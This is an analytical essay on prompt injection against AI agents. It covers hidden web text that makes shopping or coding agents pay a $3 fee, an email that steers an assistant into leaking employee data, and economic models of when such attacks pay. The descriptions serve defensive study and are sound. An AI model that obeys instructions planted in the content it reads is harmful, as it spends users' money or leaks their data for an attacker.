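# Raising attacker cost as a security goal: when it justifies imperfect defenses against prompt injection

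## Prompt injection, its attackers and the idea of security by cost

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and generates text. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The name dates from 2022, when most such models could do little more than answer. Companies have since turned them into agents by connecting them to tools that can send email, browse the web, run code or make payments. The damage an injection can do grows with what those tools can do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security firm Forcepoint, who rate a browser assistant that can only summarize as low-risk and one that can send email or process payments as a high-impact target.

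For example, a user might ask a shopping agent to buy the cheapest replacement filter that fits their water jug. The agent compares prices on several shops' pages, one of which belongs to an attacker. That page looks like an ordinary product listing, but its code also contains a sentence, positioned off the edge of the screen, stating that automated buyers must first pay a $3 verification fee to a certain account. If the model treats that sentence as part of its task, the agent pays the fee. The user may well still get the filter, and could easily overlook a $3 charge on a card statement.

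The example closely resembles a real attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), the security company Zscaler describes a website made to look like the documentation of a Python library. The attackers had filled it with keywords so that it would rank highly in search results. Text hidden from human visitors told any agent working on a coding task to buy a $3 license key, by card or cryptocurrency, to clear an error. Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool but no real money and ran it on 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. It is unclear whether any agent outside the laboratory has paid. The attackers' wallet had received payments, but they were for larger amounts, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams.

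### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hostile text into the system. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a drive-through customer who, while ordering a burger and fries, tells the order-taker to ignore its instructions and hand over the cash. A shopper who talks a store's chatbot into an unauthorized discount is doing much the same thing.

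Indirect prompt injection requires no access to the system. The attacker places the injected text in content that an agent later reads while handling an innocent user's request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They observed that people had until then mostly attacked their own copy of a model or a public chatbot. They described injections in web pages that the attacker promotes through search engines, in code repositories, in emails, and in text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. *Generative AI Models* (2024) mentions another hiding place, Unicode tags, which are characters that software processes but does not display.

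Greshake and colleagues also expected attackers to have a practical incentive to use injection, because it takes less technical skill and money than older attacks on language models and requires almost no knowledge of the model or control over it. The $3 fee fits this description, since its author needs only a web page and a few sentences of English.

Hidden text still reaches current systems. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF file and asked for complete worked answers. The visible page had five questions, but one version of the file also contained a sixth that readers could not see and text-extraction software would find. Both assistants solved it, although they had noticed something odd about the document. The result is mild because an extra algebra problem does not conflict with anything the user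 wanted, and a model that solves one might still refuse to send money. But the user had no way of knowing that the assignment had changed.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The agent's software assembles one long text that contains the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request for a filter, then whatever the tools have returned, including everything on the attacker's page. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far, appends one, and repeats. The sentence about the verification fee goes through the same computation as the user's request. When the model's output is a request to make a payment, the software makes the payment.

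Older software had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it. Many websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into an SQL database command, so a visitor could type in a command of their own. The fix is the parameterized query, in which the programmer sets the command in advance and passes the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets that input as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (which publishes its staff's names in this form), warned against expecting the same fix for language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", whereas a database handles instructions and data differently.

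Developers try to add the missing distinction by training models to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything else that looks like an instruction, putting markers around outside content, and running filters that search for injections. David C regards these measures as an overlay on a technology that lacks the distinction underneath. Training teaches the model what a marker means, so a marker around the attacker's page makes the model less likely to obey the sentence about the fee, but does not guarantee that it won't. Filters also struggle because recent injections often contain no suspicious command and read like routine office correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares catching them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

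None of this proves that a secure model is impossible. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem. Schneier on Security calls injection unsolvable, at least for today's models, but says it is unknown whether anyone could build an immune model that takes trusted commands and untrusted inputs through the same channel. The safer reading is that no one has a method for building one, and that anyone deploying an agent now has to plan for some injections to work.

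The attack success rate, usually written *p*, is the share of exposures or attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. An exposure is one occasion on which an agent reads a planted injection. If 1,000 shopping agents read the attacker's page and 20 of them pay the fee, *p* is 2 percent.

An attack success rate means little unless the test conditions are also given. OpenAI reproduces an injection that outside researchers reported to it in 2025, an email posing as a follow-up on a company restructuring. The email claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, it worked 50 percent of the time when the user asked for deep research through the day's emails on the new-employee process. A different request, or a safeguard that blocks the outgoing message, would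 give a different *p* for the same email and model. Zscaler's four out of 26 is a count of models rather than exposures, so it is not an attack success rate in this sense, and Zscaler had deliberately set no spending limit on its agent.

### Guarantee and cost

A defender can aim for a guarantee that the attack will fail whatever the attacker writes, as parameterized queries provide against SQL injection. Or the defender can accept that the attack sometimes succeeds and try to make it so expensive relative to its payoff that attackers do not bother.

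Agents can have guarantees too, but these come from the software around the model. David C recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that limits what the system can do, than into keeping hostile text away from the model. He likes a rule that came out of a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, a shopping agent could not pay anyone while reading a stranger's web page. An agent whose software releases money only to shops the user has approved cannot pay the $3 fee, however persuasive the page is. But it also cannot buy the filter from a cheaper shop the user has never heard of, and finding that shop was much of the reason for having the agent. Asking the user to confirm each purchase, as OpenAI's agents do, keeps the flexibility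 but gives up the guarantee, since a person who wants the filter may approve a plausible-looking fee.

Security by cost has a long history outside computing. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, points out that no safe is impenetrable, and that safes differ in how long they take to open, what resources that requires, and how much evidence it leaves. The American testing organization Underwriters Laboratories rates the best safes as resisting attack for 15, 30 or 60 minutes. The class names in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) also indicate the attacker's equipment. TL-15 safes resist tools, TRTL-60X6 safes resist tools and torches, and TXTL-60X6 safes resist tools, torches and explosives.

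A burglar would probably need longer than the rated fifteen minutes, because the testers work in a laboratory with the best commercial equipment. Blaze notes that a government container rated at zero minutes against forced attack may still take an hour or more to open in the field, and attract considerable attention. A buyer has to match the rating to the likely thief. The rating can also become outdated, because a tool unknown at the time of the test can shorten the opening time substantially.

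In some respects, the comparison with safes makes defenses against prompt injection look better than they are. A burglar has to work at the safe, where every extra minute raises the chance that someone notices. The attacker who wrote the $3 fee can often rehearse on his own account with the same model for as long as he likes. Testers also understand steel far better than anyone understands language models, so a rating in minutes is more reliable than any estimate of the effort an injection takes. And a burglar who has drilled one safe still has to drill the next, whereas an injection that works on one agent may work on thousands of others running the same model. Safes share this last problem to some extent. Many contain relockers, devices that jam the bolts when they detect an attack, and on mass-produced safes an expert can predict where these are and drill around them. Makers of the most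 expensive safes may place relockers at random, so that knowing their positions in one safe doesn't reveal their positions in another.

OpenAI has nonetheless publicly adopted raising attackers' costs as a goal. In October 2025 it launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a cycle in which OpenAI searches for new injections, partly with its own automated attacker, then trains the agent against them and repairs the surrounding safeguards. The post says this cycle "can make attacks increasingly difficult and costly". OpenAI compares injection to online scams that target people, thinks it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and calls deterministic guarantees against it "challenging". In March 2026 the company added the complementary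 aim of designing systems so that a successful manipulation does limited damage, which reduces what the attacker gains.

The December post does not estimate the cost or identify the attackers it is meant to deter. A rating of "safe" would need to include both, at least roughly, because without them it is hard to tell whether an improvement has made attacks unprofitable or only somewhat less profitable. Security specialists also disagree about whether high but imperfect protection is acceptable for agents at all.

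### The attackers

The people who might plant an injection want different things:

- Mass fraudsters want small sums or login details from a large number of strangers, and do not care which ones; Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on scam emails written to manipulate the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant at once.
- Organized criminals with chosen victims spend time on one company or one wealthy person because a single success can pay for months of work, and criminals are already developing tools for injecting agents, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.
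- States want intelligence, access or sabotage, and pay for these out of a budget, with no need to recover the money from the victim.
- Political actors want to change what people read and believe, for example by getting a search assistant to repeat propaganda or leave out an inconvenient source, a use that Greshake and colleagues foresaw in 2023.
- Vandals and pranksters want disruption or a laugh, and may be satisfied if an agent deletes files or simply stops working.
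- Researchers want to find the flaw and publish it or report it, as several did within weeks of the Atlas launch, when, according to Fortune (2025), they showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent.

Security by cost looks most promising against the fraudster behind the $3 fee. If one exposure in a hundred leads to a payment, he earns an average of three cents per exposure, and he profits only if his total takings exceed what he spent writing, testing and planting the injection. A defense that cuts the rate to one in ten thousand leaves him three hundredths of a cent per exposure, which may not cover the cost of getting the page in front of an agent. The same defense may not deter an intelligence service that wants one official's mailbox, because a single success could be worth almost any number of failures. The prankster may not weigh costs against gains at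 all. Whether an imperfect defense is good enough therefore depends on which of these attackers a higher cost deters and how much of the harm the others cause.

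## Economic models of when an attack pays

No single victim of the $3 fee can tell whether the scheme makes money. Schechter and Smith (2003) argue in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* that an organization using widely shared software can be at risk even if a thief would spend more on finding a flaw in it than he could steal from that organization. The thief can use the same flaw on everyone else who runs the software, so he compares his costs with what he can take from all of them. A day's work would never be worthwhile for one shopping agent that can spend $3, but it might be if the same attack worked on a hundred thousand such agents.

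Schechter and Smith mostly analyzed outsiders who steal for money, and assumed that these thieves do not start attacks on which they expect to lose money. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, later applied the same assumption to attacks on ordinary internet users. This work predates today's language models, but the reasoning applies to any attacker who has to spend before earning.

### Profit and break-even reach

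Suppose that *N* agents read a planted injection. Only a share *q* of them are worth hijacking, since the rest cannot make payments or have access to nothing the attacker could sell. The injection works on a share *p* of those, which is the attack success rate. Each success brings the attacker a take of *v*, meaning his gain after the cost of turning it into money. Each exposure costs him *c*, the marginal cost, which might be the price of an advertisement that brings one more agent to the page. Before the first exposure he has already paid a fixed cost *F* for finding a working injection and setting up the campaign. If *s* is the chance of punishment and *L* is its cost to him, then:

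expected profit = *N*(*qpv* − *c*) − *F* − *sL*

Leaving punishment aside, the campaign breaks even when:

*N* = *F* / (*qpv* − *c*)

This number of exposures is the break-even reach. It exists only if *qpv* is larger than *c*. Otherwise, each additional exposure adds to the attacker's loss.

As an illustration, let *F* be $150, a plausible price for a ready-made tool, and let *v* be the $3 fee. Assume that 1 percent of the agents are worth hijacking and that exposures are free. At a success rate of 10 percent, each exposure earns the attacker 0.3 cents on average, so he needs 50,000 exposures to get his $150 back. At 1 percent he earns 0.03 cents per exposure and needs 500,000. All these inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to one of them, the marginal cost:

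| Marginal cost per exposure | Break-even reach at *p* = 10% | Break-even reach at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| A hundredth of a cent | about 52,000 | 750,000 |
| A tenth of a cent | 75,000 | none: the attack never pays |

With a marginal cost of a tenth of a cent, the attack cannot pay at any scale if its success rate *p* is below *c*/(*qv*), which is 3.3 percent in this example. A defense can therefore make this fraud unprofitable even if agents still obey three injections in every hundred.

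When *c* is close to zero, that threshold nearly disappears. If a defense cuts *p* tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as many exposures, which cost him almost nothing. A lower *p* then deters him only if something else caps *N*. The number of agents looking for a given Python library may be limited, a search engine may drop the page, or a payment company may close the account. Suppose the cap is 100,000 exposures. At a 10 percent success rate, the attacker takes in $300 and makes a $150 profit. At 1 percent, he takes in $30 and loses $120. With that cap, the campaign loses money once *p* falls below 5 percent.

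A defender can also try to raise the fixed cost *F*. If exposures are free, doubling *F* has the same effect on the break-even reach as halving the success rate *p*. But attackers can share a fixed cost. Once someone has published a working injection, the next attacker pays only for the web page, though they still face the same low success rate.

Breaking even may also not be enough to motivate an attacker. His own time belongs in *F*, and he could have spent it on ordinary phishing, so few attackers would probably run a campaign that clears $150 after two weeks' work. A defense that fails to deter him may still be worth having. With 100,000 exposures, cutting *p* from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the number of hijacked agents with something to lose from 100 to 10, whether or not the attacker makes a profit. This benefit shrinks if he responds by reaching more agents, which he can easily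 do when exposures are free and unlimited.

### Detection as a cap on reach

Schechter and Smith's thieves face a cap of this sort, because using a flaw can reveal it. They first consider a serial thief, who exploits the same unreported flaw against one victim after another. Each theft brings him some expected loot, less an expected fine. Each also carries a chance that the defenders notice how he got in and repair the flaw for everyone. The second theft takes place only if the first did not expose the flaw, the third only if neither of the earlier two did, and so on. Adding up this series gives the value of the flaw to the thief:

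value = (expected loot − expected fine) / chance of exposing the flaw per theft

If the chance is 5 percent, the thief can expect to use the flaw 20 times. Doubling the chance to 10 percent halves what the flaw is worth to him, even if nobody convicts a thief or blocks an attack in progress. Halving the success rate of each theft also cuts the value by at least half, and by more if he risks a fine, because the expected fine stays the same.

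The same calculation works for the $3 fee. If each exposure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of alerting someone who can shut the campaign down, the expected reach is 100,000 exposures, and the attacker makes an average profit of $150 at a 10 percent success rate. Doubling the chance of detection or halving *p* would reduce that profit to zero. A company that cannot make its model much more resistant may therefore get the same economic effect by detecting planted pages sooner. A $300 fee would bring in a hundred times as much per success, but many more users would notice it on a card statement.

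Schechter and Smith assume that detecting an attack leads to a repair that works. A software company can often fix the specific flaw, but training a model against a newly discovered injection does not guarantee that the injection will stop working. Detection may therefore lower *p* without ending the campaign. Closing the attacker's payment account may do more to end it.

An injection on a public web page looks more like what they call parallel theft, in which the thief automates the attack and hits as many targets as possible before anyone can deploy a repair. They assume that a thief caught at any one target can lose the loot from all of them, so each additional target adds both loot and a risk of losing everything. If all targets hold the same amount and each adds 1 percentage point to that risk, the thief does best to stop at about 50 targets, where he has an even chance of losing everything.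 If each adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, he does best to stop at about 50,000.

The added risk is small when every target has the same defenses, because an attack that has worked against one target will probably work against the next. Schechter and Smith therefore recommend varied, customized defenses. They also prefer security tools that thieves cannot obtain, since a thief who can buy a tool can practice against it. Both recommendations are hard for companies that sell agents to follow, because their customers mostly use the same model behind the same filters, and the attacker can be one of those customers.

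### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, classifies attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds much less than double the cost. Phishing is scalable because, once the infrastructure is in place, sending 10 million emails takes hardly more time or money than sending 5 million (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*). A targeted attack requires effort for each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

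A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a spammer with the same budget. Herley takes a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes that it cost the same amount to run. A targeted attacker with $2,800, who spends an hour on each person at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker must make up that factor through a higher success rate, a larger take per success, or both.

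A higher success rate alone will not make personalized attacks pay. Herley cites an experiment in which 16 percent of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72 percent, 4.5 times as many, fell for personalized ones. Even if personalization raised the spammer's response rate by the same factor, he could spend no more than a few thousandths of a cent per email on it.

The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who have far more to take than the average person, and must be able to identify them in advance. Wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2 percent of people in the United States have above-average wealth. But the same concentration means that almost no one else is worth an hour of a criminal's time, which Herley offers as one reason most people who neglect basic precautions come to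 no harm.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that someone who attacks a whole population faces the sum of everybody's defensive efforts. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, for instance, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts it opens are worth. Security specialists often say that a system is as strong as its weakest link, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) restates the idea for AI, saying that an attacker needs one path that works while the defender must account for every path. This reasonably describes a determined attacker facing one company.

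A mass attacker's return from injection therefore depends on the average success rate over all the agents that read his page. Suppose half of them adopt a perfect defense and the other half keep a success rate of 10 percent. The average falls to 5 percent, and the break-even reach in the example above doubles from 50,000 to 100,000. The unprotected users benefit too, because an attack with a smaller reach no longer pays. An imperfect defense that lowered every agent's rate to 5 percent would have the same effect.

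Finding the right victims also costs attackers money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of false positives, people the scammer pursues who never pay. If an attempt costs *C* and a viable victim yields a net gain of *G*, attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of viable victims exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*). When 1 percent are viable, each must yield at least 99 times the cost of an attempt. This also explains why the scammers say they are from Nigeria. Sending the first email is cheap, but corresponding with everyone who replies is expensive, so the scammer tells a story absurd enough that only the most gullible reply.

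If attacking everyone does not pay, the attacker must find features that distinguish good victims from bad ones. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) gives the example of an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed in a population where one person in 10,000 is a viable victim. The attacker has to find a feature that is 500 times more common among viable victims than among the rest. To identify such a feature, he needs a large collection of past victims, which he does not have unless he already knows how to find them.

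Injection considerably weakens this obstacle. An attacker can build victim selection into the injection by telling any agent with a payment tool to use it. Agents without one ignore the instruction, and the attacker loses nothing on them beyond the exposure. The attacker doesn't have to correspond with victims either, because the agent makes the payment without further help. The cost of finding viable victims returns when the attacker steals documents or passwords, because someone has to sort through and sell them.

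### Repeated tries against one victim

For an attacker who wants one particular executive's mailbox, another try pays as long as *pV* exceeds the cost of the try, where *p* is the chance that it succeeds and *V* is what success against that victim is worth to him. The number of other people he could reach doesn't matter. If *V* is $1 million and *p* is 1 percent, he can afford to spend up to $10,000 on each try, and an email costs almost nothing. A defense that cut *p* to 0.01 percent would still leave him willing to spend up to $100.

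If the attempts are independent and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that the first 100 all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A defense that stops 99 percent of attempts might make a mass campaign unprofitable and still leave this executive more likely than not to lose the mailbox.

Detection limits how much an attacker can gain by retrying. Suppose each failed try also carries a 5 percent chance that someone notices and shuts him out for good. Each try then has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 4.95 percent chance of getting him caught (5 percent of the 99 percent that fail). Even if he never gives up, his chance of eventually succeeding is 1/(1 + 4.95), or about 17 percent.

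With detection, lowering *p* is useful again. Cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the chance of eventual success to about 2 percent. Without detection, the attacker could offset the same cut by sending ten times as many emails. But this kind of detection does more to prevent success than to discourage attempts. An attacker who loses nothing when the defenders shut him out may as well try. He is deterred only if his preparations are expensive compared with 17 percent of *V*, or if being identified would hurt him.

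Real tries are not independent, so the figure of 63 percent could be too high or too low. An average success rate of 1 percent might mean that every injection works one time in a hundred, because the model's output varies from run to run. It might also mean that one injection in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends the same email a hundred times still has only a 1 percent chance of success. But if he can rehearse on his own copy of the agent, he can discard the 99 failures and succeed on his first live try without risking detection. Attackers also raise *p* by learning from failures and rewriting their text, while defenders who notice the failures can lower it. A measured success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a persistent attacker would do, unless the test allowed him to rehearse and revise.

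### Who gains from a defense

A company that buys protection cares mainly about attacks on itself. Schechter and Smith observe that a potential victim has two goals, to make attacks unprofitable and to be the last target an attacker would choose. Being low on the attacker's list helps because someone may catch the attacker or repair the flaw before the company's turn comes. But a company can only move down the list if another moves up. If an attacker turns from one company's well-defended agent to another's weaker one, the first company sees far fewer attacks, but the total harm may hardly change.

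How much a defense displaces attacks onto other victims depends on how freely the attacker can switch targets. An attacker who puts an injection on a public web page, and pays nothing for each exposure, does not choose who reads it. Protecting some readers reduces his income without giving him a reason to attack the others harder. He does choose which model to write for, however, and may tune his injection to a competitor's agent if one company's agent becomes too resistant. A targeted attacker looking for any rich company can switch victims more freely, while one who wants a specific ministry's files cannot switch at all.

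Sharing information about attacks helps defend others as well as the company that pays for it. Schechter and Smith argue that thieves will avoid an organization known for reporting what it learns from attacks, because robbing it puts all their later thefts at risk. They cite Goldberg and Nold's research, which found that burglars were less likely to rob homes that showed signs that the occupants would report a burglary. An agent company that publishes the injections it discovers might gain the same reputation, if its competitors can act on the information before copycat attackers do.

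A defender must also decide how much to spend before the first attack. Imagine an agent with ten weak points that cost $1,000 each to repair. The attacker knows which are cheapest to exploit, but the defender doesn't. The attacker always exploits the cheapest one left and gives up once the defender has repaired the three cheapest. Repairing all ten in advance costs $10,000. If each attack does $1,500 of damage, waiting for the three attacks and repairing each weak point afterwards costs $7,500, including the damage. If each attack does $10,000 of damage, waiting costs $33,000.

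So waiting can be rational when the developer is very unsure where the attacks will come from, can survive the first few, and can see them when they happen. A developer learns nothing from a $3 fee that no user reports. OpenAI's automated attacker provides some of the same information without waiting for a victim, but it finds the weak points that are easiest for software to find, which may not be the easiest for a criminal.

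These calculations use the victim's loss, which can be far larger than the attacker's revenue. In the campaign with 100,000 exposures and a 10 percent success rate, the attacker hijacks 100 useful agents, takes in $300 and makes a $150 profit. If each victim spends $300 on replacing cards and checking what else the agent did, their losses total $30,000. It would therefore be worth spending thousands of dollars to prevent the campaign. People who never fall victim are harmed too. Herley thinks the harm spam does to everyone who has to deal with it may be many times what spammers earn. For agents, the equivalents include filters that block legitimate pages and repeated requests to confirm a purchase.

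The gap can also protect people, because a criminal who gets access to something valuable may have no way to turn it into money. Herley's 2014 article describes how banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and forward it by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule is usable only once or twice before banks start reversing the transfers, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. An attacker who hijacks an agent that can send cryptocurrency doesn't need mules, but if the agent pays by card, much of the difficulty remains because a cardholder who notices the charge can dispute it.

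The protection disappears when the attacker does not want money. Herley gives the example of the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. They erased his digital life but caused him no direct financial loss. Schechter and Smith distinguish competitors and terrorists from thieves for this reason. A competitor can gain from damage to a rival, and a terrorist values the damage itself, so neither needs a buyer. For them *v* grows with the victim's loss, and a defense that only makes stolen goods hard to sell has no effect.

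### Tailored attacks at low cost

Herley's explanation of why most people escape targeted attacks depends on human attention being expensive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will do the same work for less. In their simple model, which has the same structure as the profit formula above, the value of an attack is the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. Until now, they write, criminals have had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers concentrate on popular software. Because they cannot afford to study each victim, they use a generic attack, such as encrypting everyone's files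 and demanding a ransom.

A language model could lower the cost of finding flaws in obscure software and search each victim's data for whatever that person would pay most to protect. Its mistakes matter less to a criminal than to a legitimate business. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10 percent of his income.

To test the idea of studying each victim, Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails, half a million messages belonging to 150 of the company's employees. A conventional tool for finding sensitive data identified slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95 percent of what it flagged was correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to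 $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with the hour's wage that Herley's targeted attacker spent on each person.

They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people the employee wrote to. It worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which no search for keywords or card numbers would have revealed. Only this model could do so reliably, and running it on the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or about $20 per employee at a minimum. A blackmailer would need a good share of victims to have a secret they would pay to hide, and the experiment found one affair among 150 people.

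To test attacks on obscure software, the researchers downloaded 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for security flaws. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them high-severity. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per high-severity flaw, excluding the researchers' time. They describe the experiment as a demonstration, not a rigorous study, and thought attacks of this kind were still too expensive to be worthwhile. They expected that to change, noting that GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

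None of these experiments involved prompt injection, but they bear on several terms in the profit formula. Tailoring raises *v*, because the attacker can look for what each victim values most. It also raises *q*, because an agent with no payment tool may still have access to a mailbox containing a secret. A hijacked agent could do some of the searching itself, at its owner's expense. If tailoring increased *q* in the earlier example from 1 percent to 10 percent and *v* from $3 to $30, at a cost of half a cent per exposure, the break-even reach at a 1 percent success rate would fall from 500,000 exposures to 6,000. The untailored attack needed 50,000 exposures even at a 10 percent success rate, so tailoring would more than offset a tenfold reduction in the success rate.

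It isn't clear how far criminals have moved in this direction. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings, while attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfake fraud, were already happening on a large scale. They expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly for economic reasons, but thought coordinated work on defense could eventually reverse this. Carlini and colleagues expected little change for states, which could already pay for as much human attention as they needed. If they are right, cheap tailoring matters most for people and small companies whose main protection has been that they were not worth an attacker's time.

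## What measurements of spam, exploits and other online crime show about attacker costs

The models assume that attackers compare what they spend with what they earn. Criminals rarely disclose either figure, so researchers have estimated them by infiltrating a criminal network, buying the goods it advertises, or recording attacks on other people's computers. These studies cover spam and flaws in ordinary software, not prompt injection, but they test the same assumption about attackers who want money.

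### How many spam emails lead to a sale

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the success rate of spam from inside Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's owners used some of the infected machines as relays to pass orders to the machines that sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of these relays. In the orders that came through, they replaced the spammers' links with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, and counted the visitors. This added no spam, because Storm would have sent the emails anyway.

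Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, orders to send almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy passed through these relays:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The site showed an error message before anyone could enter card details, so some of the 28 might not have paid. If all of them had, the campaign would have taken in $2,731.88. Herley's example of a campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800 matches these figures. The researchers estimated that they saw about 1.5 percent of Storm, which implies pharmacy sales of about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $3.5 million a year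 if it never stopped sending. A security specialist at IBM had estimated Storm's income from spam at millions of dollars a day.

On these figures, a million emails brought in $7.86. Spammers who advertise for someone else's pharmacy typically keep about half, so they would have earned slightly less than $4. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost just under $80, about twenty times as much. At that price, a spammer would have lost money however many emails he sent, so the profit formula gives no break-even reach.

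Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues infer that the botnet's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. Email addresses that Storm stole from infected computers support this, since they turned up on the mailing lists for both the pharmacy campaign and the emails that spread Storm itself, which only its owners would send. If so, an extra email cost them almost nothing, and their main expense was labor, which the researchers guess at two or three good programmers. But nobody outside the operation saw its accounts, so the claim that it was profitable rests mostly on its having continued.

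The large email providers already filtered spam very well. On the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy emails into the inbox, Yahoo let in about 2, and Hotmail let in none. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective filtering, and a mass attacker's income depends on the average over everyone he reaches. Still, once mail servers began refusing email from known spam sources, spammers had to send through other people's infected computers, which is how large botnets arose. Spam continued, but a business that anyone with a mail server could once enter now apparently required a botnet. The researchers thought spammers' remaining profit margin might be thin enough for new defenses to eliminate.

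The researchers also warn strongly against using their rates in any other context. Chance could have moved the count of 28 pharmacy purchases by about ten in either direction. The rate also depends heavily on what the email asks for. To infect more computers, Storm also sent emails that linked to a fake electronic postcard site, where visitors could download a program. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and one in every 265,000 emails led someone to download and run it, about 47 times the rate for pharmacy purchases. The success rate of prompt injections could differ just as much between those that request a $3 payment and those that ask the agent to open a file.

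### The payment bottleneck

A spam campaign earns nothing until a buyer's money reaches the seller, so *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the whole route from email to payment and delivery. One Viagra advertisement, sent by the Grum botnet, linked to a site with a Russian domain name and a server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the package came from Chennai, India.

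The researchers wanted to know which of these steps offered spammers the fewest alternatives. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam and used software to visit a selection that covered almost all the domains in real use. They grouped pages with similar content and identified 45 sales programs, the businesses that supply spammers with a storefront and pay them a commission. These programs used 69,002 domains to sell drugs, replica luxury goods and software. The researchers then tried to buy something from each major program to find out which bank received the money, and completed payment in 56 of 120 attempts. A few banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the goods advertised in the spam.

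This explains why cutting off payment could work better than filtering. Spammers can easily replace a blocked domain, and one botnet filled its spam with millions of junk domain names to make blacklists less useful. A seller who loses his bank has to persuade another one to take him on. The two defenses also affect different terms in the profit formula. If a better filter had stopped 90 percent of the pharmacy emails still getting through in 2008, the 28 sales would have fallen to about three, but Storm's owners could have restored them by sending ten times as many emails at almost no cost. If the pharmacy could not have collected card payments, the take *v* would have been zero for every buyer, including those whose mail provider had no filter, and sending more emails would not have helped.

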